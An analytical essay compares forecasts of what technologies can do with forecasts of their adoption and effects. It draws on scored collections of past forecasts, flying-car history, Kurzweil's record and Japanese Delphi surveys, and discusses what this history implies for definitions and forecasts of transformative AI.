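# Forecasts of what technology can do and forecasts of its adoption and effects: the historical record and its bearing on transformative AI

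## Capability, adoption and impact as three things to forecast

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict which machines and techniques will exist, when they will arrive and what effects they will have. Governments, armed forces, companies and think tanks have done it in an organised way since the mid-twentieth century, and have produced many dated predictions that researchers can now check.

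Technology forecasts are of three kinds. A capability forecast concerns what a technology will be able to do by a stated date, whether or not anyone uses it. An adoption forecast concerns how many people or firms will use it, or how much they will use it, by a stated date. An impact forecast concerns what its use will change, such as output, employment or daily habits.

Commentators often hold that past forecasters predicted capability well but adoption and impact badly. Whether they are right matters for AI because many of the most discussed AI forecasts concern "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. These are forecasts of impact, so a forecaster could predict every technical milestone correctly and still be wrong by decades about when that change happens.

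### The flying car

Scoring old forecasts requires a rule for deciding whether the predicted event happened. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) checked several hundred predictions for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and explained the rule with flying cars. A forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true, because engineers had developed them by then, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by 2010 failed, and they were still not commonplace when Mullins wrote. Mullins calls an event's having happened its "realization", and the share of forecasts that came true is their realisation rate.

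The forecast that flying cars would exist was a very safe one. According to a history of the flying car by the business news site Quartz (2026), the Arrowbile, a two-seat plane that could also drive on roads, first flew in February 1937. Three set out from Santa Monica for Cleveland, and two arrived. *Fulton Airphibian FA–3-101*, published by the pilots' association AOPA, records that in 1950 the Airphibian became the first such vehicle to win approval from the US Civil Aviation Administration. The Aerocar flew in 1949 and gained its certificate in 1956. Hardly anyone bought these vehicles. Production of the Arrowbile stopped after five, and the Aerocar's maker built six.

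Henry Ford predicted in 1940 that "a combination airplane and motorcar is coming". Quartz notes that he died in 1947 without seeing it arrive. But the Arrowbile had made its trip to Cleveland three years before Ford's prediction. The prediction was already out of date if he meant that such a vehicle could be built, and wrong if he meant that ordinary people would own one. We can't tell from his wording which he meant, and many old forecasts are ambiguous in the same way.

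The case of flying cars is still open. Fortune (2025) reported that the AirCar, made by the Slovak company Klein Vision, was certified as both a car and an aircraft, and that production was possible in 2026. Popular Science's *This $1M flying car can reach speeds of 155 mph* puts its price at $1 million. In November 2026, the finance chief of the Chinese carmaker Xpeng claimed that a launch in China could be months away (Euronews, *Flying cars could launch in China in months, says Xpeng*, 2026). Two weeks later, Xpeng's founder announced that type certification of its piloted aircraft was in the final stage (第一财经, *何小鹏：全球首张有人驾驶eVTOL TC认证进入最后阶段*, 2026).

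The meaning of "flying car" has shifted. The Beijing newspaper 新京报, in *飞行汽车离真正落地还有多远？* (2026), cites a definition from China's society of automotive engineers that covers electric aircraft with vertical take-off, including models that only fly. If these models became common, whoever scores a forecast that flying cars will be common would have to decide whether they count.

### From first demonstration to measurable effect

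Between a working prototype and a changed economy lie several steps, and each calls for a different sort of knowledge.

To forecast the demonstration of a technology, a forecaster mostly needs physics and engineering. Flying cars are hard to design because, as the aerospace engineer Ella Atkins explained in a remark that Quartz reprints, adding the parts of a plane to a car barely affects the car, but adding the parts of a car to a plane makes the plane much worse. Specialists can calculate these effects, though, and the laws of flight don't change while they work.

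Whether a product is affordable depends on manufacturing costs and regulators. The Arrowbile cost $3,000, although the government competition that led to it had aimed for a $700 airplane. A later design, the Terrafugia Transition, received a US airworthiness certificate in January 2021, but within four weeks the company had laid off at least 80 American employees and moved operations to China. Virginia's aviation department thought the Transition's price of $350,000 to $400,000 might have been too high for such a limited vehicle. Price and demand also depend on each other. The Aerocar needed more buyers before a cheaper model could be made, but too few people would buy it without one. Its designer had a manufacturer ready to begin serial production if there were 500 orders, but found roughly half that number.

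Wide use of a technology also depends on habits, rules and other people's plans. In the 1970s Ford commissioned a study that put potential Aerocar sales at 25,000 a year. But federal officials disliked the idea of thousands of commuters overhead, and new car-safety rules would have made the vehicle too heavy to fly. Economists call the spread of a technology through its possible users diffusion, and often draw it as an S-shaped curve. As with the Aerocar, diffusion can stall for reasons that are not technical and that designers never consider.

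Where the customers are organisations, the obstacles to adoption are duller and probably more common. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026), a column on the economics of forecasting, lists procurement, compatibility checks, training, and staff who like their existing routines. Its best example is software that finds cavities in dental X-rays. Dentists did not mind the help, but they chose one supplier, VideaHealth, because it offered a coloured overlay they could show to patients, many of whom never return for a filling after the diagnosis. Even perfect knowledge of the software's accuracy would have helped little in forecasting its sales.

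Forecasting a technology's measurable effects requires knowing how people will reorganise around it. Digitopoly gives the example of digital music. MP3 compression made it practical to send songs across networks, and the popularity of the file-sharing service Napster showed that people wanted them. There were no licences or payment systems to match, so for some years the visible effects were lawsuits and falling revenue. Over the next two decades, streaming changed how the industry produces, distributes and charges for music. Digitopoly concludes that nobody can forecast such effects, because the relevant knowledge is scattered among thousands of firms and users who have not yet made their decisions. That seems too strong, since a forecaster might get the rough size or direction of a change right without foreseeing the companies that bring it about.

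The steps also build on one another, which has a consequence for any comparison of track records. If an effect requires wide use, and wide use requires a working technology, then for a given date:

P(impact) = P(capability) × P(adoption, given capability) × P(impact, given adoption)

Suppose a forecaster is right to be 80 per cent confident at every step. The capability then arrives on time in 80 per cent of cases, wide use in 64 per cent and the effect in about 51 per cent. A forecaster who confidently predicted all three would have the worst record on impact without being any worse at judging it. Delays also add up, because an effect arrives only after the capability, the adoption lag (the time from first availability to a given level of use) and any time needed for reorganisation. Conditional forecasts, which predict one thing assuming another has happened, are a fairer test of skill,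 but old forecasts seldom take that form. Some effects can also come before wide use, because investors sometimes spend heavily on a technology before it has many users, and that spending has effects of its own.

### Three claims and a popular saying

The common view of forecasters' record contains three claims, and each could be true without the others.

One claim is that capability forecasts mostly came true. Testing it means deciding how much the date matters. A machine that arrives forty years late counts towards the share of forecasts that came true, but it is no use to anyone who planned around the forecast. A high share is also weak evidence of forecasting skill if many of the predictions were safe.

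Another is that forecasts of adoption dates were wrong in a consistent direction, usually too early. A useful measure of this is the signed error, which is the year the event happened minus the year forecast. In Mullins's example, a technology due in 1990 that emerged in 1987 has an error of minus three years. If the errors are large but average out near zero, forecasters were imprecise but not biased. However, the average leaves out events that have never happened, because they have no date. It would therefore exclude the forecast that flying cars would become commonplace, even though that forecast was far too early.

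An ideal test of the claim that forecasters did worse on effects than on capabilities would compare the same people's forecasts of both, over the same period and with equal precision. But effects are harder to state precisely, and a vague forecast gives the scorer more room to be generous or harsh.

Amara's law combines much of this in one saying, usually worded as people overestimating the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimating it in the long run. The attribution to Roy Amara, who was president of the Institute for the Future, an American forecasting organisation, is broadly sound, but the date is uncertain. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) gives 1978. Paul Saffo, who worked under Amara from 1984, told the science writer Matt Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, that the saying probably first appeared in a report from the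 1960s or perhaps the 1970s. Saffo added that other people named the law and that Amara was uncomfortable with having it named after him. Ridley notes that it is often misattributed to Arthur C. Clarke.

The idea predates any firm date for Amara's version. Futility Closet also quotes the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider, who in 1965 described as "a modern maxim" the very similar idea that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten. The quotation collection WIST (2023) includes a 1996 version from Bill Gates, which compares two years with ten.

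These versions differ in subject and time scale. Licklider's is about what can be done, which is closest to capability, while Amara's is about effects. Ridley reckons that people expect too much of an innovation over its first ten years, too little over its first twenty, and get it about right at fifteen. At ten years, then, Ridley would expect overestimates and Gates would expect underestimates. A law with no set lengths for the "short run" and "long run" can fit almost any record, so it is better treated as a source of hypotheses than as evidence. It does add the idea, missing from the three claims, that forecasts of effects might be too high over short horizons and too low over long ones.

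### Definitions of transformative AI and related milestones

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) gives two definitions, a conceptual one based on comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions and a second, more detailed one. The reference entry *Transformative AI* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers, contrasts the term, which describes effects on the world, with "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "superintelligence", which describe what a system can do.

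It is easy to underrate how large a change "transformative AI" refers to. In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser (2019) complained that most readers took the term to mean something like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business talk. To correct them, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. On these measures, the change after the industrial revolution is far larger than the changes from the Black Death and both world wars. However, *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares several earlier definitions and finds it far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would consist of.

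A definition by growth rate replaces the comparison with a number, such as world output growing ten times as fast as it does today. Statisticians could then determine whether the definition had been met, though only some time afterwards. But such a definition could miss one of Karnofsky's routes to transformation, through surveillance and autonomous weapons, which might reshape political power while barely changing output. A definition can also include a growth rate and still describe a capability, as when it refers to AI that *would* multiply growth if firms used it wherever it was profitable.

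Karnofsky's more detailed definition mixes capability and impact, and any one of three conditions is enough to meet it. AI might be able to do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that people later credit with a new industrial revolution. It might be able to do the tasks that make up most jobs, at roughly what human workers cost. Or an AI-centred technology such as surveillance might itself become the main driver of such a transition. The jobs condition can be met without anyone using the system, whereas the surveillance condition requires the transition to happen.

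Other milestones range from measures of ability to measures of effect. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats progress as a rise in an agent's expected performance across all computable tasks, or some other very broad set, and excludes the measurement of social progress from its scope. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from researchers at Google, also focuses on ability, proposing a cognitive framework for measuring what systems can do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used both a definition of AGI with commercial conditions and the writer Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their importance to society, for its panel of experts and skilled amateur forecasters.

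| Milestone | What has to be true | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Broad task performance (*From AGI to ASI*) | An agent does better on average across a very wide range of tasks | Capability |
| High-level machine intelligence, older sense (Karnofsky) | AI can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human | Capability |
| AGI in OpenAI's charter | AI can do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level | Capability, with tasks chosen by economic value |
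| High-level machine intelligence in later surveys | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Capability and cost |
| Transformative AI, jobs condition (Karnofsky) | AI can do, unaided and at about human cost, the tasks behind most full-time jobs or over half of wages in 2016 | Capability and cost |
| AGI for the expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | A system on sale beats 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Capability, cost and availability |
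| Growth threshold | World output grows at a stated multiple of its present rate | Impact |
| Technological Richter Scale (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI matters as much as credit cards (level 7), electricity (8), agriculture (9) or the rise of humans (10) | Impact |
| Transformative AI, conceptual definition (Karnofsky) | AI brings a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution | Impact |

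OpenAI's definition of AGI is the one most likely to mislead, because it describes a capability in economic terms. A system that could do most valuable work would meet the definition as soon as it was completed, before any firm had bought it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) nevertheless describes the definition as emphasising economic impact.

The clauses about cost and sale in the middle rows cover part of what adoption requires. Whether a system meets a cost limit depends partly on the price of computing and the level of wages, neither of which is determined by the system's capability. Whether it is "commercially available" depends on a company's decision to sell it, which lawyers and regulators can influence, so a system that a laboratory kept for its own use would not qualify, however capable. Neither clause requires customers. The mixed definitions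 require roughly the stage that the AirCar has reached, with certificates and a price.

Even when transformative AI is defined by its impact, a forecast with a date can end up closer to a forecast of capability. Open Philanthropy gave at least a 10 per cent chance that transformative AI would be developed by 2036. Muehlhauser explains in a footnote that the effects need not have appeared by then, as long as AI has more or less "locked in" the transition. In the same way, the industrial revolution's eventual effects may have been assured by 1810, when most of them were still to come. The prediction is coherent, but it would be very hard to check in 2036. An observer in 1810 would have found little in the statistics to confirm that the industrial revolution's later effects were assured.

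*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes much of the apparent disagreement about AGI dates to different definitions. Some of the rest is about whether one row of the table will lead to another. Karnofsky conceded that neither definition of transformative AI strictly implies the other, but thought that anything meeting the detailed one would "quite likely" meet the conceptual one. For the jobs condition, this is a forecast that if AI can do the work at a given price, it will quite likely transform the world. The history of other technologies is more informative about this forecast than about the rest of the argument.

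## Collections of old forecasts scored against what happened

Several researchers have collected old technology forecasts and checked how many came true. The share they judged correct ranges from 14 to 89 per cent. Much of this range comes from differences in the researchers' rules for what counted as correct, though forecasters also differ in skill.

### How many of the predicted technologies arrived

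*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions from those years about new technology and its effects with what happened. Fewer than half came true, even counting changes that were still under way at least 36 years after the prediction. Forecasters with general technical expertise did at most slightly better than others, and specialists in the subject did no better than anyone else. Predictions that things would stay the same were no more likely to be right than predictions of change.

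In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published a list of 100 technical innovations that they called very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade the forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes the five grades, which ran from "Bingo", for a remarkable prediction that had come true, through "Okay" and "Not Yet" to "Oops" and "What?". About 45 of the 100 forecasts passed, meaning that their average grade was "Okay" or better.

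Kahn and Wiener had expected far more. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive, and finds support in their second list of 25 "less likely" innovations. They gave those even odds, give or take a factor of five, or between 17 and 83 per cent. They should therefore have considered anything on the main list more than 83 per cent likely.

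Three of the four worst-rated forecasts were failures of capability, which is some evidence against the popular view, since that view implies that most of the misses were machines that worked but that nobody wanted. Two of the three were human hibernation, for hours or days and for months or years. The other was cheap and reasonably effective ground-based missile defence, a forecast that also involved cost. Only the fourth, the use of nuclear explosives for digging, mining and power generation, was mainly a failure of use. American engineers had already blasted a huge crater with a nuclear device in 1962, but the method never became ordinary practice.

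The four best-rated items were cheap high-capacity communication, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, multiple uses for lasers, and "pervasive business use of computers". The last is an adoption forecast. But eight items from the top and bottom of a list of 100 are weak evidence. A product that worked but sold badly would probably have received a middling grade, so these eight items may underrepresent such failures.

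Albright found that about 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50 per cent in every other field. A proposed explanation is that computing capability was already rising steadily and its cost falling steadily in 1967, so forecasters could extend those trends.

Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, found a similar divide in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). They took 81 predictions about land warfare, nearly all for 2020, from five 1990s sources, one of them a novel. Ten senior army scientists graded the predictions they felt competent to judge, on a scale from 0 to 1. Predictions about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65.

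The overall average was 0.76, much higher than Albright's figure, but the test was easier to pass. A prediction counted as entirely true if at least one technologically developed country had a system that had passed its qualification tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. Kott and Perconti deliberately ignored how widely armies had fielded the system, because armies often wait for a war before they buy. If every prediction graded at least half true counts as a pass, 81 per cent passed. On a third measure, 89 per cent pointed to a line of research that had advanced and still attracted investment. This is a poor measure of accuracy, because forecasts of machines that don't yet exist can count as successes.

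Some choices, though, worked against the forecasters. Kott and Perconti turned hedged statements, such as that a technology might be possible if research went well, into flat predictions that it would be available. Their list also contains contradictions, so it could not have scored full marks whatever happened. For example, one prediction is that aircraft will shoot each other down with high-power lasers, and another is that laser weapons will not be available on aircraft at all.

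### How good the dates were

Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, applied a stricter test to about 300 technology forecasts. The event had to happen within 30 per cent of the forecast's time horizon on either side of the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded only if the event came between 1997 and 2003. About 38 per cent of forecasts for up to ten years ahead passed, and 14 per cent of longer ones did. The army researchers' figure of 76 per cent is probably higher more because of their test than because of the forecasters, since they checked whether the technology existed by the end of the period, not whether it arrived near a particular date.

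Mullins, a co-author of that study, later applied the same tolerance to long-range forecasts on six subjects, from demographics to technology, in 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. Of 761 forecasts clear enough to assess, Mullins could check 435. About 35 per cent of those succeeded.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions of 1890–1940 | Fulfilled, or on the way, by the 1970s | Under half |
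| Albright | 100 innovations predicted in 1967 | Average grade of "Okay" or better from eight judges | About 45%; about 80% in computing and communication |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 technology forecasts | Happened within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to ten years ahead; 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts, ten or more years ahead | Happened within 30% of the horizon | 37% for technology; 18% for the economy |
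| Kott and Perconti | 81 military predictions of the 1990s | A tested, marketed or fielded system existed by 2020 | 76% on average |

Surprisingly, Mullins found that distance made no difference. Forecasts for ten years ahead succeeded 34 per cent of the time and forecasts for more than 20 years ahead 37 per cent. But a proportional tolerance is much kinder to distant forecasts. The number of years in which an event can count as a success is

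window = 1 + 2 × 0.3 × horizon

which gives seven years for a ten-year forecast and 19 years for a thirty-year one. Mullins also estimated how often a random guess would succeed if an event could fall anywhere in a 59-year span. The chance is about 12 per cent at ten years (7 ÷ 59) and 32 per cent at thirty (19 ÷ 59). Measured against luck, the ten-year forecasts did well, and those for more than 20 years ahead did only a little better than guesses.

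Averaged over all horizons, a random guess would succeed 21 per cent of the time. Forecasts drawn from experts succeeded 17 per cent of the time. The test showed only that no forecasting method was significantly worse than guessing, which does not support Mullins's conclusion that every method beat it.

Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether an event will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. Experts had produced the most forecasts that eventually came true, but quantitative methods had produced the most accurate ones. The finding about experts did not hold in the later collection. By Mullins's counts, 19 of 58 expert forecasts had come true, on time or not, compared with 52 of 78 forecasts made by extending quantitative trends. Nearly all those expert forecasts came from a single panel, run by the RAND Corporation in 1964, so they are weak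 evidence about experts in general.

Fye and colleagues and Mullins both found forecasts as likely to be too early as too late, which doesn't support the claim that forecasters are usually too early. But average timing errors exclude forecasts of events that have not happened, which make up 187 of the 423 forecasts used for the statistics in the larger collection. Some of the 187 are population or growth figures that were never reached, rather than late technologies, but excluding all 187 still hides some of the most over-optimistic forecasts.

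Forecasts of events that had already happened push the average the opposite way. In 1964 the RAND panel predicted that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, but the bazooka dates from 1942. Mullins set aside 12 forecasts with very large errors, and in five of them the event came before the forecast. Such cases count as events that arrived early, but the forecasters more likely had something else in mind. Because the data contain both sorts of error, an average near zero is weak evidence that forecasters were unbiased.

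Neither study separates when a technology first worked from when people adopted it. Two other records cover adoption, and they conflict. TechCast, a long-running forecasting project, predicts when technologies will reach 30 per cent adoption in industrialised countries. Kott and Perconti report that, in the project's yearly checks, the average error for forecasts made ten years ahead ranged from three years in one direction to one year in the other. That would be an excellent record, but the project relied on expert opinion, apparently without sales figures, to decide when a technology had reached 30 per cent.

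Steven Schnaars reviewed business forecasts in his book *Megamistakes* and came to a much gloomier view. He estimated that only about 20 per cent prove accurate, according to *Flawed Forecasts*, a 1989 review in The Christian Science Monitor. In passages collected in a LessWrong post, *quote dump for megamistakes*, he calls most forecasts of growing markets "grossly optimistic". He makes one exception, for computers, where even boastful sales forecasts came true. If he is right, forecasts about computing were more accurate than others on how many people would buy the machines, as well as on what the machines could do.

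### Whether forecasts of effects did worse

Wise provides the only direct comparison in these collections, and found that predictions of the effects of technology were less accurate than predictions of technological change. The comparison is close to ideal because both kinds of prediction came from the same country and the same half-century, and one researcher scored them. The difference was statistically significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the gap was not necessarily large.

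The figures from Mullins seem to provide a second confirmation. Forecasts about technology succeeded in 47 of 128 cases (37 per cent), and forecasts about the economy in 17 of 91, which Mullins gives as 18 per cent. The rate for the economy was the lowest of any subject and slightly below the 21 per cent expected from guessing.

Most of those 91 forecasts, however, have nothing to do with the effects of a technology. A typical one is that world output will grow by 3.5 per cent a year from 1990 to 2000. Nine in ten came from scenarios or economic models, many of them published by international bodies. Mullins also excluded every causal forecast ("Because of X, Y will happen") on the ground that nobody could verify it. Forecasts of what a technology will change usually take that form. The collection therefore compares forecasts of technology with forecasts of national and world economies, and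 provides little evidence about forecasts of technology's effects.

The record of forecasts for whole economies has some indirect bearing on forecasts of a technology's effects. A person who predicts that a new technology will bring output to a certain level must also get right everything else that moves output, such as population, oil prices and government policy, and the record suggests that few people can. A forecast that a technology will *add* a certain amount to output avoids this difficulty but is harder to check, because no one observes what output would have been without the technology.

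Differences in method may also explain part of the gap. Extending quantitative trends was the most successful of the widely used methods in the whole collection, with a success rate of 48 per cent, but only a tenth of the economic forecasts used quantitative methods. Mullins accepts that it would take a larger sample to tell whether economies are harder to forecast or whether people had used worse methods on them.

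The sources that Kott and Perconti used also contained many predictions about how armies would fight in 2020, which are predictions of effects. Scoring these might have allowed a comparison with the technical predictions, but they left them out as beyond the scope of their study. They did remark that many seemed "exceptionally prescient". This is only an impression, but they had read both kinds of prediction, and it does not fit the idea that forecasts of effects are always the weaker ones.

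### Ray Kurzweil's predictions

The widest disagreement over a single forecaster's record concerns Ray Kurzweil, an inventor whose books contain long lists of dated predictions. Kurzweil has claimed that 127 of 147 predictions were correct, or 86 per cent, including 12 that were off by a year or two. Dan Luu, a programmer who scored the records of several futurists, checked a Wikipedia list that an article had cited in support of this claim and found 7 per cent of its predictions correct.

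*Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) used volunteers to grade 172 predictions about 2009 from Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and their results fell between the two. In one group of nine people, 42 per cent of the grades were "true" or "weakly true", and in a second group 30 per cent were. Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 predictions about 2019, and the results were worse. Slashdot reported that the assessors rated 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false.

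Some of the forecasts that missed were wrong about what technology could do. Kurzweil expected computer chips made of carbon nanotubes by 2019, but manufacturers were still using silicon then. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu points out that this forecast started from an inflated figure. Kurzweil put the annual gain at the time at almost half a year, when it was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

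Other misses concern ordinary use. The same book predicted that personal computers would be built into clothing and jewellery by 2009, and that phone calls would "routinely" include three-dimensional images by 2019. Engineers could put a computer into a jacket well before 2009, but people did not wear such clothes.

The volunteers graded only whether predictions came true, so their results don't separate errors about capability from errors about adoption. One reader who commented on Armstrong's results thought that Kurzweil had done much better on software than on hardware or biology, which suggests that lack of customers was far from the only reason his predictions failed. Another noticed that Kurzweil seems to call a thing "common" once it is on sale, at any price and however few people own it. If so, part of the gap between 86 per cent and 42 per cent reflects the difference between capability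 and adoption, because Kurzweil counts a success when a product goes on sale, while other judges wait until they see people using it.

Luu also scored the physicist Michio Kaku at 3 per cent and Patrick Dixon at 10 per cent. Both came from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, so Luu had not picked them for their failures. Luu chose the people with good records from memory, which Luu admits is a much weaker method. They include the engineer Steve Yegge at 50 per cent and the economist Bryan Caplan at 100 per cent. Caplan did so well mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against other people's rash ones.

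Luu credits deep knowledge of a field for most of the better records, which conflicts with Wise's much older finding that specific expertise made no difference. Wise deserves more weight on this point because Luu's sample was chosen partly because its members had been right, which makes it a poor basis for judging why some forecasters do better.

### How scoring can flatter capability forecasts

Scoring forecasts without a deadline favours forecasts of capability. Once someone has built a machine, the forecast that it would be built stays true, so the share of capability forecasts that have come true can only rise over time. Use of a technology can fall again, and a forecast of output in a given year is settled once that year ends. In the collection that Mullins checked, about 35 per cent of forecasts came true near their date and about 56 per cent came true at any date. If a critic ignores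 deadlines for inventions but enforces them for effects, a gap of about 20 points will appear between forecasts of equal quality.

Forecasts that a technology will exist are also easier to fulfil. One working example anywhere in the world was enough for the army researchers, whereas an adoption forecast needs thousands or millions. The scoring is not at fault, but a higher score for capability need not reflect better judgement. Kott and Perconti recommend scoring readiness precisely because it is easier and more objective than scoring adoption or impact. If other researchers take that advice, most scored forecasts will be about capability, and it will remain unclear how well people forecast effects.

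Vague wording raises scores for everyone. In a comparison of predictions by experts and psychics published by the Center for Inquiry (1997), counting partial hits raised the experts' hit rate from 16 to 35 per cent and the psychics' from 6 to 14 per cent. Dividing a prediction into parts has a similar effect. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long journeys but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first part false and the second true, so a failed prediction and a safe one together scored 50 per cent.

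Vagueness should raise the scores of forecasts of effects more than those of forecasts of capability, because effects are harder to state precisely. That would make the gap between them look smaller than it is. Discarding vague forecasts could instead create a gap or widen one. Kott and Perconti dropped statements such as "growing role of information", which a judge today would almost certainly have marked correct. The forecasts of effects that remain after such filtering are those with numbers, which are easy to get wrong.

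Which forecasts survive matters most when the forecaster is famous. About 80 per cent of the predictions in H. G. Wells's *Anticipations* of 1901 were at least partly right, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction*, but people still read Wells partly because so many of his predictions came true. In 2014 the press celebrated Isaac Asimov's fifty-year-old predictions for that year as highly accurate, but he was the only expert in the comparison with psychics who had no hits.

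People also remember spectacular mistakes. *Futurism's Track Record*, an online discussion, includes a warning that anyone who picks old predictions unsystematically will end up with the people who were right and those who were spectacularly wrong. *Failures in technology forecasting?* examines three famous cases in which scientists are supposed to have dismissed a technology shortly before it arrived, and finds them less clear-cut than the usual accounts suggest. Such selection makes forecasts of capability look more accurate than forecasts of effects only if people remember inventions that came true and social predictions that did not. The popular view may well have arisen that way. Selective memory is less likely to explain results from complete lists such as Kahn and Wiener's, although someone still had to choose the list.

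A sympathetic scorer can also excuse a failed prediction by changing what it was about. Asimov predicted colonies on the moon by 2014. Scientific American attributes the failure to a lack of will, desire or courage rather than technology. That may be right, but Asimov predicted that the colonies would exist. Excusing him because they could have been built treats an adoption forecast as a capability forecast. If scorers do this often, they will count failed adoption forecasts as successful capability forecasts, and the capability record will look better than it should.

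None of these studies marks forecasters down for developments they failed to mention. A panel could predict ten minor gadgets correctly, overlook the most important invention of its time and still get a perfect score. Kott and Perconti call this the most serious limitation of their work, since a country that fails to foresee a weapon may face an enemy that has it. Ignoring missed developments also raises the scores of forecasts of effects, so it can't by itself explain why those forecasts score lower.

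Wise's result is harder to explain by the scoring, because the allowance for changes still under way applied to both inventions and effects. But forecasters may still have judged society at least as well as technology, since a predicted effect normally fails to occur if the machine never arrives. If half of the machines arrived, and forecasters were right about the effects of four in five of those, only 40 per cent of the predicted effects would have come true, even though the forecasters understood society better than engineering.

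## Expert panels that dated both invention and use

Nearly all the expert forecasts that Mullins scored came from a single American panel. Japan has a much larger record, because its government has surveyed experts about future technologies since 1971. The eighth survey, published in 2005, asked when each technology would work and when people could use it. The same experts therefore forecast both steps for the same technology, which is close to the comparison missing from most scored collections.

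### How a Delphi survey works

The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method to draw one forecast from many experts. The organisers send every expert the same questionnaire, which asks when each event on a list will happen. They then send out a summary of the answers and ask the same questions again. Some experts move towards the majority, so the range of answers narrows. Organisers can add more rounds, but the Japanese surveys normally have two.

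The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) has run Japan's surveys since the fifth. According to NISTEP's *Science and Technology Foresight Survey* (2005), more than 170 experts chose the 858 topics of the eighth survey. The institute sent 4,219 questionnaires, and 2,659 experts replied. It sent the second round only to those who had replied, and 2,239 answered again. For each topic, it used the median date as the forecast and the middle half of the answers as the range.

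横尾 and 小柴 found in *第10回科学技術予測調査「分野別科学技術予測」の詳細分析* that the median date changed for only about a fifth of the topics in the tenth survey's second round, after experts had seen their colleagues' answers. These dates tended to shift later, by two or three years, and changes were more common when the question was about use in society or the event was far off.

However, experts can agree on a forecast and still be wrong. In the sixth survey, they forecast that scientists would be able to clone livestock from body cells by 2015, but researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997, just after the experts had answered. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, blames the use of the median, which can hide a far-sighted minority.

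### The RAND panel of 1964

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer's study for RAND, the first large Delphi survey of future technology, included forecasts of both capabilities and uses. One capability forecast was that "general immunizations" against viral and bacterial diseases would be available in 2000. One forecast of use concerned a light rocket weapon, which the bazooka had already made out of date.

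Mullins's researchers found that the immunisation forecast also seemed to have come true before 1964, because vaccines against individual diseases had existed since the early 1900s. But the panel may have meant a single treatment that protects against infections in general, in which case the forecast failed.

Mullins gives two figures for the panel's successes, 11 of the RAND study's 61 forecasts in one table and 10 of 61 expert forecasts in another. Both counts are probably right, because the two groups of 61 differ slightly. The RAND group includes one forecast from a scenario exercise, and the expert group includes one from a different document. The successes in each table also add up to 152, which the first table's would not if the RAND study had only 10. The error is probably in the study's printed success rate of 16.4 per cent, which is 10 out of 61. The rate for 11 out of 61 is 18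 per cent, still a poor record.

### How many of the Japanese forecasts came true

The first Japanese survey had 644 topics and looked ahead to 2000, and the fifth, in 1992, had 1,149. The topics covered both capability and adoption, and the wording usually showed which. Some described scientists explaining or developing something, others described it coming into practical use, and others described it coming into widespread use. The widespread-use topics, which are adoption forecasts, made up 19 to 31 per cent of the topics in each of the first five surveys, according to *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*, from Japan's Institute for Future Engineering.

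Some of the forecasts look impressive today. The 1971 panel expected a worldwide network for booking transport and hotels by 1980, and the 1987 panel expected a nationwide system for exchanging second-hand goods to be widely used by 1994. Yokoo counts both as at least partly realized and notes that every survey described services people now get from the internet.

Expert groups have judged whether each topic was fully, partly or not realised. The table shows their verdicts from about 20 years after each survey.

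| Survey | Topics | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 644 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 656 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 800 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 1,071 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 1,149 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

For the ninth survey, experts reassessed all five earlier surveys and judged that around 70 per cent of the topics had been at least partly realised. This most often quoted figure depends heavily on the middle grade, "partly realised", which a topic could receive if some of its content had come about, or if it had come true from some points of view but not others.

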